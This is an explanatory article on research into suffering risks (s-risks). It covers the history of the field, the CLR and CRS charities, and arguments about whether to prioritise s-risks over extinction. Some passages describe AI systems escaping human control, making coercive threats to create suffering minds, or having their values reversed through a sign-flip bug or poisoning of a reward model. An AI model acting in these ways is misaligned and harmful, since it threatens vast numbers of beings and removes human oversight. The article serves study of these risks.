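# S-risk research: the effort to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale

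## What s-risks are and how research on them began

An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of events that would cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts. People who study s-risks mostly consider futures in which civilization spreads beyond Earth or runs enormous numbers of minds on computers, and many of the resulting beings lead terrible lives. Their suffering could be a side effect of someone's other aims, or someone could inflict it deliberately. Two small charities, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in London and the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), do much of this research. Hardly anyone disputes that suffering on this scale would be bad, but people disagree about whether it is likely enough to matter, whether preventing it should come before preventing human extinction, and whether anything done now would reliably help.

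### How the definition changed

The current definition of s-risks comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, an essay that David Althaus and Lukas Gloor published in September 2016 and last edited in August 2019. Max Daniel had given an earlier definition, based on past suffering, in *S-risks*, a 2017 talk at a conference in Boston. He defined them as risks of severe and cosmic suffering, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". In the revised essay, Althaus and Gloor instead compare the suffering an event would cause with expected future suffering, which is the amount in each possible future weighted by that future's probability. They count only the suffering that present action could influence.

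The change matters because the future may be so much larger than the past. Suppose one event would cause a hundred times as much suffering as all of Earth's history, and another a billion times as much. Anyone who gives the second event a one-in-a-hundred chance should expect at least ten million Earth-histories of suffering. Even if the first event were certain, it would add only a hundred-thousandth of that amount. It would easily pass the early test but be negligible under the current one, and someone who wants to reduce suffering would usually do better to focus on the second event. The restriction to suffering that people can influence has a similar purpose. Althaus and Gloor accept that suffering no one can influence may be far greater than the rest. Counting it could set the threshold so high that nothing humans might do or prevent would meet it.

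The revised definition is less crude than the early wording but harder to apply, because it depends on how much suffering the future is expected to contain. Two researchers can agree on how much suffering an event would cause and still disagree about whether it is an s-risk, because one of them expects a worse future than the other. Althaus and Gloor also give no numerical threshold for "significant".

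### S-risks and existential risks

Both definitions grew out of the idea of existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2002 as a risk whose outcome would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Althaus and Gloor objected that this definition groups extinction and vast suffering together, although many moral views rank them very differently. They also complained that people often used "existential risk" to mean only extinction, which left out the quality of the future.

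Bostrom also sorted risks by scope and severity, on a grid that Daniel used to introduce s-risks. Scope is how many individuals an outcome affects: one person, a region, everyone alive, or everyone alive plus all later generations. Severity is how bad the outcome is for each of them. A fatal car crash has terminal severity but only personal scope. Torture for the rest of one's life is arguably worse for the person than the crash, and Daniel gave the lives of chickens in battery cages as a real case of something worse than never having existed. Human extinction affects all future generations and removes everything of value. Daniel placed s-risks beyond extinction on both axes because they threaten sentient life throughout the universe and would add something terrible, not just remove what is valuable. Daniel thought their severity was roughly comparable to that of factory farming.

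Lucas Perry classified s-risks slightly differently when introducing the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018). He gave them the same scope as Bostrom's existential risks, but raised the severity from "terminal" to "hellish".

S-risks are the worst risks on the grid, in both scope and severity, because Daniel defined them that way. Whether preventing them is the best thing to do also depends on how probable they are, how far anyone can reduce them, and how many people are already trying. Daniel therefore rejected the argument that preventing s-risks is best because they are the worst risks and preventing the worst risks is best.

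Daniel's talk presented s-risks as a subclass of existential risks, but this turned out to need qualifying. Althaus and Gloor give the example of an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. The event is an s-risk because it has about a million billion times as many victims as there are people alive today. But there are ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one, so on most views such a civilization has come close to realizing its potential. It has fallen short only in the weak sense that the unhappy beings could have been happy too. Conversely, if humanity dies out and leaves an empty universe, that is an existential catastrophe but not an s-risk. An AI that escapes human control and fills space with suffering minds would be both.

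How far the two categories overlap depends on what counts as humanity's "potential", which is a moral question. In a June 2019 note, Daniel imagined a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Only someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could call that humanity's full potential. Someone who thinks that no future with vast suffering could count as success will regard every s-risk as an existential risk.

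### Longtermism and suffering-focused ethics

S-risks seem important mainly because of two ideas. The first is longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority, since far more beings may live in the future than live now and present choices may affect how their lives go. The Center on Long-Term Risk draws on this reasoning in an introductory guide, which presents reducing s-risks as one candidate for top priority among causes aimed at the long-term future.

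The second idea is suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give primary or particular importance to preventing suffering. Some adherents hold that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, while others hold only that it takes a great deal. Althaus and Gloor express this difference as a normative exchange rate, the amount of happiness needed, on a given view, to counterbalance one unit of suffering. If the lives in their example are equally intense, a person would judge that future worse than nothing only if they required more than ten billion units of happiness for each unit of suffering.

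Neither idea implies the other. A longtermist who weighs happiness and suffering equally may care most about human survival. Someone with suffering-focused values may doubt that anyone can steer the far future and prefer to work on factory farming today. The founders of s-risk research mostly accepted both ideas.

### Tomasik's essay

The research goes back to Brian Tomasik's essay *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), which he began in December of that year and revised several times, most recently in July 2019. Tomasik, a data scientist who runs the website *Essays on Reducing Suffering*, asked whether the spread of humans or their descendants into space would increase or reduce total suffering. He put the probability of an increase at about 70 percent. The estimate leaves out happiness, so even if it is right, only people who give suffering very great weight could conclude from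 it that colonization would be bad on balance.

Tomasik looked for ways space colonization might reduce suffering and asked whether each had a counterpart that might increase it. For instance, humans might find planets full of suffering wild animals and rescue them, but they might equally carry Earth's wildlife to barren planets, and nobody has found any alien animals. Colonization could also increase suffering more generally, because it would make more energy available for computation. Life on a planet's surface captures a tiny fraction of its star's output, and a spacefaring civilization could use far more. Unless very few of the computations involved suffering, running more of them would increase it.

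Tomasik used a small model to compare colonization from Earth with the possibility that aliens would otherwise colonize the same region less humanely. Suppose colonization by aliens causes 1 unit of suffering and colonization under human values causes 0.5. Suppose also that there is an even chance that Earth's expansion is not guided by human values, for example because a rogue AI takes control, and that it then causes as much suffering as the aliens' would. Earth's expansion then causes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 units in expectation. If Earth does not expand, the expected suffering is P, the probability that aliens colonize the region instead, so expansion causes less expected suffering only when P is above 0.75. Tomasik found so high a probability hard to defend, given how little anyone knows about why no aliens have appeared. However, the inputs are assumed, and different numbers can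 reverse the result. Tomasik gave this as a main reason for remaining unsure whether colonization from Earth would do more harm than good.

In the essay, Tomasik argued that people who want to reduce suffering should let others pursue their plans for space in exchange for stronger safeguards against suffering there, rather than try to keep humanity on Earth. Somebody would probably continue developing the technology anyway, and a good chance of getting part of what one wants seemed better than a small chance of stopping it altogether. Tomasik also compared the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which strategies that never defect first have tended to do best.

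### From the Foundational Research Institute to two charities

Volunteers founded the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) in July 2013. It had no expenses that year and spent $28,422 in 2014, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page. The predecessors of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Swiss charity, ran FRI's activities in 2015, and FRI later became an EAF project. Most of FRI's audience came from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reasoning to benefit others as much as possible.

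Althaus and Gloor's 2016 essay and Daniel's 2017 talk gave the program its name and brought it to that audience. Althaus and Gloor credited Tomasik with having "essentially coined the term" suffering risk. Their essay challenged the habit of talking as though humanity faced either extinction or utopia. Daniel spoke to people new to the idea, and opened with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which an operator breaks the will of an uploaded human mind by making it live through months of solitary confinement in a few seconds. As Daniel said, one such victim is not an s-risk, but the operator causes a great deal of pain without wanting to cause it for its own sake. Daniel also took seriously the worry that s-risks were too strange an idea to attract support, and replied that people had ridiculed concern about superintelligent AI only ten years earlier.

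On 6 March 2020 FRI became the Center on Long-Term Risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained that the old name had come to seem "confusing and grandiose" for such a small group, and that British law protects the word "institute", which mattered because the staff had just moved to London. They deliberately left "suffering" out of the new name because they had found that academics associated the word with direct charity or activism on present-day causes. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) gave up its public brand at the same time but kept its name for its legal entities, which has led to some confusion about which body became which. EAF was the parent organization throughout, and its *EAF/FRI are now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* (2020) describes FRI as "our research project".

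In the same year, Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Reducing Suffering* entry. CLR left its parent, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), soon afterwards. It registered as a charity in England and Wales in July 2021 and moved its operations there at the end of that year. EAF decided in 2024 to close, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024), and passed donations on to CLR. EAF entered formal liquidation on 16 December 2024 and was no longer active in 2025.

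### The two organizations today

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has nine staff, four research affiliates and six trustees, and it took on eight summer fellows in 2026, according to its *Team* page. Tristan Cook leads it as managing director. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports that Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025 and that Mia Taylor, who took over the research side, left that August. Both now sit on the board. CLR was seeking $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget, mainly to hire researchers and a community coordinator.

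The Center on Long-Term Risk's latest full accounts are for 2024, when it had 17 employees, an income of £2.31 million and expenditure of £2.36 million, according to the Charity Commission's *CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK* entry. Income had fallen from £3.38 million in 2022, while spending had risen. The 2024 spending total overstates how much research the money bought, because about a quarter of it, £602,134, went on rent and maintenance, compared with £856,649 on staff. The center has since given up that office.

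Institutions supply most of the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) funding. In 2024, grants made up £2.09 million of the £2.27 million it received in donations. CLR's list of institutional funders includes Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Community Foundation Ireland, Macroscopic Ventures and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given CLR more than $1.2 million by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit, has unusually close ties to CLR. Jonas Vollmer co-founded both organisations, and CLR has previously advised Macroscopic Ventures on its grants.

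CRS is far smaller. In its donation appeal, *CRS Fundraiser 2025*, the Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) reported a team of seven, equal to about five full-time posts, and reserves of $75,000. Its yearly budget had been around $125,000, all from individual donors, and it expected to need at least $200,000 for 2026. When a reader asked how seven people could live on so little, one of the founders answered that many of them worked part-time, that pay was moderate, and that the founder needed no regular salary.

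Baumann and Vinding still work at CRS. Baumann is also a trustee of CLR, and Tomasik advises both charities.

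## How advanced AI and digital minds could lead to vast suffering

In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) sorted s-risks into three classes by cause. In incidental s-risks, suffering is a side effect of some other aim; in agential s-risks, someone causes it on purpose; and natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. Baumann described the scenarios as informed guesses and thought that together they might account for only a small part of the danger, because future risks may be as hard to foresee now as the atomic bomb was for medieval scholars.

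Factory farming is the usual precedent. Few people who eat meat want animals to suffer, but miserable conditions are the cheapest way to meet the demand. By 2020, about 70 billion land animals were being killed for meat each year, according to DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2023). Baumann does not count factory farming itself as an s-risk, because an s-risk would have to exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude.

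### Suffering as a side effect

Suppose a powerful AI has a goal unrelated to anyone's welfare. Daniel used the stock example of an AI that makes paperclips. More resources help with almost any goal, so the AI expands into space and builds factories, computers and programs to run them. Some of those programs might be able to suffer. Althaus and Gloor argue in their essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk that an AI with no concern for suffering would run such programs for even the slightest benefit. Even if they took only a small share of its resources, the suffering could be vast. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites estimates that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity could eventually colonize tens of millions of galaxies.

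Useful programs might suffer because pain may be the simplest way to guide behavior. Sotala and Gloor point out that evolution gave animals pain for this purpose. They also draw on a theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as escape, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and relationships. An AI in full control of its workers might have more use for the specific responses than for play. However, evolution could only modify existing animals, and an AI designing workers from scratch might find something better than pain. DiGiovanni accepts that nobody knows how hard it would be to design capable minds that suffer little or not at all. If it is very easy, this kind of s-risk is unlikely by default.

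An AI might also cause suffering by simulating people to study their psychology, or by simulating the evolution of life to estimate its chance of meeting aliens. Bostrom calls the harm done to such simulated minds "mindcrime". A faithful simulation of evolution would include predation and disease, and removing them could make the results less accurate. But the simulations would cause suffering only if they were detailed enough to be conscious, and an AI that could get the same answer from a cruder model would have no reason to run a more detailed one.

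Vast suffering could arise even if no AI escapes human control. Bostrom has imagined an economy of uploaded human minds in which anxious workers are more productive than happy ones. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be mostly happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that this would be true only if economic pressure happened to favor well-being. People might also fill games with sentient characters who exist only for players to hurt. Even an AI that valued happiness could cause great suffering if it prioritized speed. By one estimate, 10¹⁴ potential lives are lost for each second that space colonization is delayed, so a strictly utilitarian AI might send out robots that suffer rather than wait for a better design.

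People might also cause suffering without noticing. Daniel worried that the first sentient AIs could be "voiceless", meaning unable to communicate in written language. Baumann (2017), in an introduction to s-risks, wrote that there is no reliable way to detect sentience in systems very different from human brains, and that many philosophers and scientists failed for thousands of years to recognize it in animals.

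The same reasoning about cost can also support optimism. Sotala and Gloor discuss Ben West's argument that people who tolerate cruelty are generally "not evil, just lazy". If growing meat from cells becomes cheaper than raising animals, factory farming could end without anyone becoming kinder. West did not think this ruled out vast future suffering, but it does mean indifference leads to suffering only while the methods that cause it are cheaper than the alternatives.

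### Whether digital minds could suffer

Most of these routes are possible only if computers can support conscious experiences. Daniel said that most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow this in principle. The view that consciousness depends on the electrochemistry of living brains leaves little room for it. If that view is right, incidental s-risks would mainly involve biological creatures, such as wildlife that settlers carry to other planets.

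If computer programs can have experiences, the amount of suffering also depends on how complex a program must be before it can suffer. The simpler the requirements, the more often an indifferent AI would create programs that meet them by accident. Sotala and Gloor also consider the possibility, taken from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, that suffering requires a specific kind of self-model, which would make programs that suffer rarer.

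Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, set the requirements very low. A reinforcement-learning agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behavior to collect more. Tomasik argued that even the simple agents of the time deserved a tiny amount of moral concern, for three reasons:

- Sentience comes in degrees, depending on how many relevant mental operations a system performs and how complex they are.
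- Reinforcement learning is a simplified version of something animal brains do.
- Unlike the ability to add, for example, this kind of learning bears on how well an agent's life goes.

Good evidence supports the second premise. Many of these agents learn from a prediction error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward just received, V(s) is the value the agent had predicted for its previous state, V(s′) is the value it predicts for its new one, and γ, typically a little below 1, discounts later rewards. A positive δ means things went better than expected. Bursts of dopamine in the midbrain follow the same pattern. But Tomasik warned against equating dopamine with pleasure. Once an animal has learned that a cue predicts food, dopamine rises at the cue, whereas most of the pleasure comes from eating. The parallel with brains is therefore much stronger for learning than for the feelings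 that matter for s-risks.

The first premise is more controversial. Tomasik defended it by noting that animal brains vary gradually, so a sharp threshold would mean that two wholly unconscious parents once had a fully conscious child. Reducing Suffering's *What Are Suffering Subroutines?* goes further and treats humans as one kind of subroutine among many, not sharply separated from simpler ones. Even so, Tomasik estimated that the agents on a graduate student's laptop might matter only about as much as one insect. A fruit fly might count for thousands of times as much as an agent per learning step, a figure Tomasik admitted to making up, but computers learn thousands of times faster.

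It is harder still to tell whether such an agent is in pain, and the sign of its rewards is not a reliable guide. Tomasik considered an agent that balances a pole and gets a reward of 0 while the pole stays up and −1 when it falls, which sounds like a life with nothing good in it. Suppose the agent runs for a fixed number of steps, T, and a programmer adds the same number, c, to every reward. The total rises by T × c whatever the agent does, so the best actions and the agent's behavior stay the same. If c is greater than 1, every reward becomes positive, but it would be absurd if adding a constant turned suffering into happiness.

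Tomasik looked for a better way to distinguish bad experiences from good ones. He considered calling an experience bad if the agent would prefer no experience at all, but an agent with a fixed lifespan never faces that choice. He also considered calling it bad if the agent tries to avoid it, but the pole balancer could equally be described as avoiding a fall or seeking balance. These problems weaken a suggestion in Baumann's typology that advanced AIs might suffer because negative rewards could make learning more efficient. A negative reward in the code is poor evidence of suffering, and an agent that receives only positive rewards could still suffer.

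AI systems have become far more capable, but theories of consciousness still differ on what would make them conscious. In 2025 researchers built a model that combines several of these theories to assess whether AI systems might matter morally. Its results for any system will depend on how much weight each theory gets. Even strong evidence that a system is conscious would not show that it can suffer, because it might have experiences without any of them being unpleasant.

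### Suffering caused on purpose

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) examines the danger from cruel rulers, focusing on four traits that tend to occur together: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy (which includes callousness and a lack of guilt), and sadism. People with these traits often seek power and may be unusually good at getting it. In the past, tyrants died, and others could sometimes restrain them. With advanced technology, a dictator might live on as an uploaded mind, with nobody left to intervene. An AI that reliably did what the dictator wanted would make this danger worse.

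Althaus and Baumann called some of their evidence "fairly weak". Hitler, Stalin and Mao seem to have had these traits and did enormous harm, but political instability and extremist ideology may explain more of that harm than personality does. Historians may also look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did harm than in those who did good. And torturing political enemies is very different from being willing to fill planets with tortured minds.

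A wish for retribution is much more common than sadism. Many people believe that serious wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation requires, and future technology could keep prisoners alive indefinitely. Sotala and Gloor describe a different scenario, in which the makers of the first superintelligent AI tell it to give everyone alive a planet or galaxy to run as they please. They argue that with billions of owners and no rules, some would almost certainly use their territory for cruelty.

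Conflict between AIs could lead to suffering that none of them wanted. Suppose two AIs are competing for resources and only one of them cares about suffering. The other could threaten to create suffering minds unless its rival gives in. If the threat works, making it uses almost no resources. But the rival might think it is a bluff, or refuse because giving in would invite more threats. The AI that made the threat might then carry it out so that others would believe its next threat, even though both AIs would have done better to reach a deal.

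DiGiovanni expects the known causes of war between rational human opponents to apply to AIs too. But AIs capable of causing an s-risk would have a strong incentive to find ways to avoid such conflicts. Some researchers hope to help by giving them surrogate goals, which would draw threats away from what people care about. Training could also produce AIs that want to do harm. It might favor spite if spiteful agents did well in competition, or a model might pick up vengefulness from human writing.

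A near miss is an AI that almost acquires the values its makers intended but has an error that makes the outcome worse than an indifferent AI would produce. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so an AI whose training fails completely will probably not try to cause it. An AI that has learned in detail what people value is more dangerous than that if something reverses its aim.

*Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a low-stakes version of this at OpenAI. Researchers were training the language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive tone. People chose the best of four continuations, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and GPT-2 learned to produce text that the reward model scored highly. A penalty discouraged it from straying too far from its original way of writing. While reorganizing the code, the team introduced a bug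 that flipped the sign of the reward. That would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the text stayed fluent. People had been instructed to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so with the reward reversed, GPT-2 soon wrote only sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

A formula in the accompanying paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), helps explain the result. Under ideal training, the probability of a continuation is proportional to ρ × e^(r/β), where ρ is its probability under the original model, r is its reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Reversing the sign of r makes the model favor fluent text that people dislike.

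Preferences can also reverse without a coding error. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), fine-tuning a reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one domain inverted its preferences in seven others. The same data had a less complete effect on the language model the reward model was built from. The finding is relevant because most developers of language models now use reward models in training. But the researchers chose harmful data deliberately, and GPT-2 in 2019 could only write text. A near miss would become an s-risk only if the AI was very powerful and nobody could correct it.

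Testing would probably reveal such an obvious reversal, but might miss a subtler error. Sotala and Gloor worry about an AI that gives too much weight to some historical value, and note that people in Victorian London opposed anesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "improper" dreams.

### Suffering in nature

Wild animals face hunger, disease, injury and predation, and animals on other planets may too. DiGiovanni notes that the Milky Way may have billions of planets that could support life, and that a future civilization might leave any animals there to suffer, as people mostly do on Earth. Baumann finds natural s-risks less worrying than the other classes. Nobody has observed life beyond Earth, and there is little reason to expect a vast new source of natural suffering to appear. If humans spread wildlife to other planets, the s-risk would be classed as incidental rather than natural.

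### How likely s-risks are

Each of these scenarios is speculative, and a skeptic could reasonably dismiss any one of them, but Althaus and Gloor argue that only one has to happen for vast suffering to result. An AI without compassion might have many possible uses for suffering minds, and only one would need to serve its goals. They cite research showing that people tend to underestimate how likely it is that at least one of several events will happen. Baumann's 2017 introduction adds that many s-risks may come from scenarios nobody has thought of yet.

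The argument is strongest if the routes are independent. Twenty independent routes, each with a 1 percent chance of producing an s-risk, would have an 18 percent chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰). But most of the routes in the literature require enormous computing power and digital minds that can suffer. If every route depended on a single condition with a 2 percent chance of being true, their combined probability could not exceed 2 percent, however many there were. The argument is therefore a good answer to someone who rejects the scenarios one at a time, but it should not persuade someone who doubts that computers can suffer.

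Daniel went further, claiming that s-risks are "not much more unlikely" than human extinction caused by AI. Daniel argued that people who worry about AI already expect superintelligence and often take digital minds seriously, so s-risks require no technology beyond what they already expect. Anyone who worried about extinction from AI but not about s-risks therefore had the burden of proof. This argument seems too quick, because an AI could kill everyone without creating any conscious programs. For a misaligned AI to cause an s-risk, digital minds must also be able to suffer, and the AI must have a use for large numbers of minds that do. Cruel rulers or careless economies could also cause s-risks, which makes s-risks somewhat more likely, but Daniel did not estimate by how much.

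Daniel also expected some listeners to be reminded of Pascal's wager, the argument that hell is so terrible that one should obey religious commands however unlikely God's existence may be. He replied that Pascal relied on one arbitrarily chosen set of ancient books and had no grounds for thinking one kind of hell more probable than another. Worries about s-risks, by contrast, draw on scientific theories and knowledge of how the world works. S-risks could therefore turn out to have a substantial probability, but Daniel's reply does not show that they do. If the evidence left only a minute probability, the comparison with Pascal would be fair again.

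DiGiovanni gives two general reasons to think s-risks are very improbable: there is no direct evidence for them, and most intelligent agents have goals other than increasing suffering. Factory farming partly counters both, because it shows people causing suffering on a huge scale without wanting to. It is weaker evidence about the future, when the most efficient methods may no longer involve suffering. The lack of direct evidence also means that estimates rest largely on judgment.

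Skeptics can also point out that whatever might create suffering by accident might create happiness too. Althaus and Gloor admit this in a footnote and give two replies. One is that anyone who gives at least some priority to preventing suffering should still expect futures shaped by indifferent processes to do more harm than good. The other is that human values are complicated, so fewer arrangements of matter would count as very good than as very bad. Their example is a Boltzmann brain, a brain that forms by chance from random particles. Many people would not care much if one felt a few seconds of bliss, but they might be troubled if it spent those seconds in agony.

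The first reply is a moral judgment and has no bearing on probability. The second depends on an intuition that someone who values any happy moment, however brief or disconnected, would not share. Still, accidental happiness does not make s-risks less likely, because they are defined by the amount of suffering, without subtracting happiness. It does affect how good or bad such a future would be overall.

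DiGiovanni's guide sounds much less alarmed than Daniel's talk. In it, DiGiovanni writes that the worst s-risks "seem much less likely" than human extinction. Both claims could be true, because Daniel compared s-risks of every size with extinction caused by AI, whereas DiGiovanni compared only the worst s-risks with extinction in general. For example, someone could consistently put extinction caused by AI at 10 percent, s-risks of any size at 5 percent and the worst s-risks at 0.1 percent. The last two estimates can differ this much because the outcomes Sotala and Gloor describe range in severity from a small part of a huge population suffering terribly to miserable lives outnumbering happy ones over the whole of the future.

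However, the case for giving s-risks priority relies heavily on the worst ones. DiGiovanni argues that turning a worst-case future into a typical one would prevent many times more suffering than removing all suffering from a typical future. So even if Daniel's comparison is correct, we can learn little from it about the s-risks that matter most to this argument. Neither Daniel nor DiGiovanni gives a probability for these worst cases.

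## Whether reducing s-risks should come before preventing extinction

Money and researchers devoted to reducing s-risks cannot also go to preventing human extinction, so supporters have to show that s-risks deserve them more. Daniel warned that it is not enough to say s-risks are the worst risks. The supporters' case combines three premises: the long-term future matters most, preventing intense suffering has high moral priority, and the worst futures contain most of the suffering that people today could prevent.

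The premise about the worst futures rests on DiGiovanni's comparison of worst-case with typical futures, and it can hold even if people can make the worst ones only slightly less likely. Suppose that in a tenth of possible futures the world stays much as it is today, and that another tenth contain a billion times as much suffering. Making the terrible futures one percentage point less likely would prevent a hundred million times as much suffering as turning all the familiar ones into paradises. Someone who also cares about creating happiness might still choose the paradises, so the case also depends on the moral premise.

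In their essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets. Each ticket is a possible future. A few win what almost everyone would call a utopia, others bring great happiness and some serious suffering, and the bad ones bring suffering on an unprecedented scale. Preventing extinction buys more tickets but often does little to improve the odds. The more weight people give to suffering, the less attractive the lottery looks, and Althaus and Gloor advise those with suffering-focused values to work on removing the worst tickets.

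People who put s-risks first concede that if the future were run by people who cared about both happiness and suffering, there would be more happiness to create than suffering to prevent. But they think it may be easier to avoid whole classes of terrible outcomes than to achieve a utopia, which requires getting nearly everything right. They also expect some easy opportunities to remain because few people work on s-risks. Thinking about vast suffering is demoralizing, whereas preventing extinction appeals to people's wish to save themselves and their families. But neglect is a good reason to work on a problem only if the work achieves something, and critics doubt that anyone can tell whether work on s-risks does.

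### A worked comparison

How people should choose depends heavily on N, their normative exchange rate between happiness and suffering. In an example with invented numbers, humanity has a 50 percent chance of surviving. If it survives, the future will contain 1,000 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and if it dies out, there will be neither.

A project that raises the chance of human survival by one percentage point has a value of 0.01 × (1,000 − 10N), or 10 − 0.1N. Another project, at the same cost, would remove a fifth of the suffering, or 2 units, from futures in which humanity survives. Humanity has a 50 percent chance of surviving, so this project's value is 0.5 × 2 × N, or N. The two projects are equally good when 10 − 0.1N = N, so N is about 9.

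The table shows how the values change with the exchange rate and with the estimate of future happiness. Suffering stays at 10 units throughout.

| N | Survival project, 100 units of happiness | Survival project, 1,000 units | Survival project, 10,000 units | Suffering project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 99.9 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 9 | 99 | 10 |
| 100 | −9 | 0 | 90 | 100 |

With 1,000 units of happiness, someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally (N = 1) should value the survival project almost ten times as much as the suffering project. At N = 10, the suffering project is slightly better. At N = 100, survival has no net value because the happiness only just offsets the suffering, and at any higher N, extinction would be better. Althaus and Gloor's general rule is that preventing extinction is good only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is greater than N.

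Raising or lowering expected happiness tenfold moves the break-even rate to about 91 or 0.9, respectively. Someone pessimistic enough about the future could therefore put suffering first without holding a suffering-focused view. Forecasts differ by far more than tenfold. Some prominent effective altruists told Althaus and Gloor that they expected a million times as much happiness as suffering, which would put the break-even rate above 90,000. Althaus and Gloor agree that the ratio is greater than one, and plausibly quite a bit greater, but they think a million is overconfident because it leaves so little room for unknown dangers. Most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures that are extraordinarily happy, so the median future may be much worse than the average.

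Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) write in *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* that most researchers who focus on reducing suffering expect, on empirical grounds, that the long-term future will be very positive. For these researchers, the best case for working on s-risks comes from fairly strong moral assumptions or from how neglected the work is.

The suffering project would also probably achieve less than it does in the example. If the same money could remove only a fiftieth of the suffering, the break-even rate would rise from 9 to 50. Nobody has natural units for comparing the best possible happiness with the worst possible suffering, so even people who know their own values well may struggle to state their N.

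### Objections to suffering-focused ethics

In a 2013 essay, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord attacked negative utilitarianism, the most uncompromising branch of suffering-focused ethics. Its strictest supporters think only suffering counts. Ord argued that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian "would support the destruction of the world (even by violent means)". Knutsson (2019), a philosopher who used to work at the Foundational Research Institute, quotes this line and objects that Ord's own favored view has a similar problem. He argues that a classical utilitarian, who counts happiness and suffering equally, should kill everyone and replace them with other beings if that would produce the greatest total well-being.

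Knutsson's reply works against classical utilitarians, but it does not make negative utilitarianism more attractive to people who reject both views. A better defense is to combine a high priority on preventing suffering with a firm rule against killing. People who do this can condemn violence, but if they give suffering enough weight relative to happiness, they must still regard a painless, accidental end to humanity as a good outcome.

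Defenders of suffering-focused ethics have their own objection to views that simply add up happiness and subtract suffering. These views imply that a large population with wonderful lives and no suffering is worse than a world where even more people live in torment, if that world also has enough people with lives barely worth living to make its total higher. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

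A high exchange rate does not avoid this problem. At N = 100, there only have to be up to a hundred times as many barely good lives. The view that no amount of happiness makes up for extreme suffering does avoid it, but implies that a mediocre world is better than a near-utopia with the tiniest chance of a single dreadful experience. Since all of these views have such difficulties, it seems reasonable to be unsure. Althaus and Gloor suggest imagining a parliament in which each moral view gets votes according to its plausibility, and they expect it would direct significant resources to s-risks. That would justify funding s-risk research, but would not by itself show that reducing s-risks should come before preventing extinction.

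### Whether survival does more good than harm

Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue that preventing extinction from causes other than AI has positive expected value. They expect humanity's descendants to have values that people today would endorse on reflection, and the technology to act on them. They also offer reasons aimed at people who think human expansion into space would itself be bad. If humans died out, aliens or some later species might colonize the same region and treat its inhabitants worse. Human descendants might rescue suffering creatures on other planets. Efforts to prevent extinction also tend to prevent smaller catastrophes and encourage international cooperation.

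Suffering-focused critics accept that survival is probably good if happiness and suffering have similar weight, but they find the other reasons for it weak. In Tomasik's model, the possibility of other colonizers favors human expansion only if they are likely enough to come and would cause enough extra suffering. If the chance is one in four, they would have to cause more than four times as much suffering as humans. Even this test favors survival too much, because a species that started millions of years later could reach less of space.

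The rescue argument depends just as heavily on guesswork. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assumed that future agents would spend 40 times as many resources on altruistic aims as on the opposite. Changing only that number, from 40 to 10, reverses their result. Hardly any evidence supports either number. Someone who wants more cooperation could promote it directly.

Critics also doubt the optimism about human values. Althaus and Gloor's point that human values are complicated, and so easily missed, would lower the expected ratio of happiness to suffering for everyone, including people with an N of 1. But many people will try to create good futures, and very few will try to create terrible ones. That seems to me the better reason to expect more happiness than suffering, but it doesn't help much in estimating whether the ratio is 10 or 10,000, and in the example above that difference determines which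 priority comes first for many people.

The cause of extinction also matters. A pandemic that killed everyone would stop humans from colonizing space, but an AI that killed everyone might colonize space itself and create minds that suffer. Work that keeps AI under control can therefore reduce both kinds of risk, although partial success might lead to a near miss. Althaus and Gloor note that greater global stability probably improves both the chance of survival and the quality of the future. They add that disaster shelters might save humanity, but the survivors might rebuild with worse values and more dangerous arms races.

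### Keeping options open

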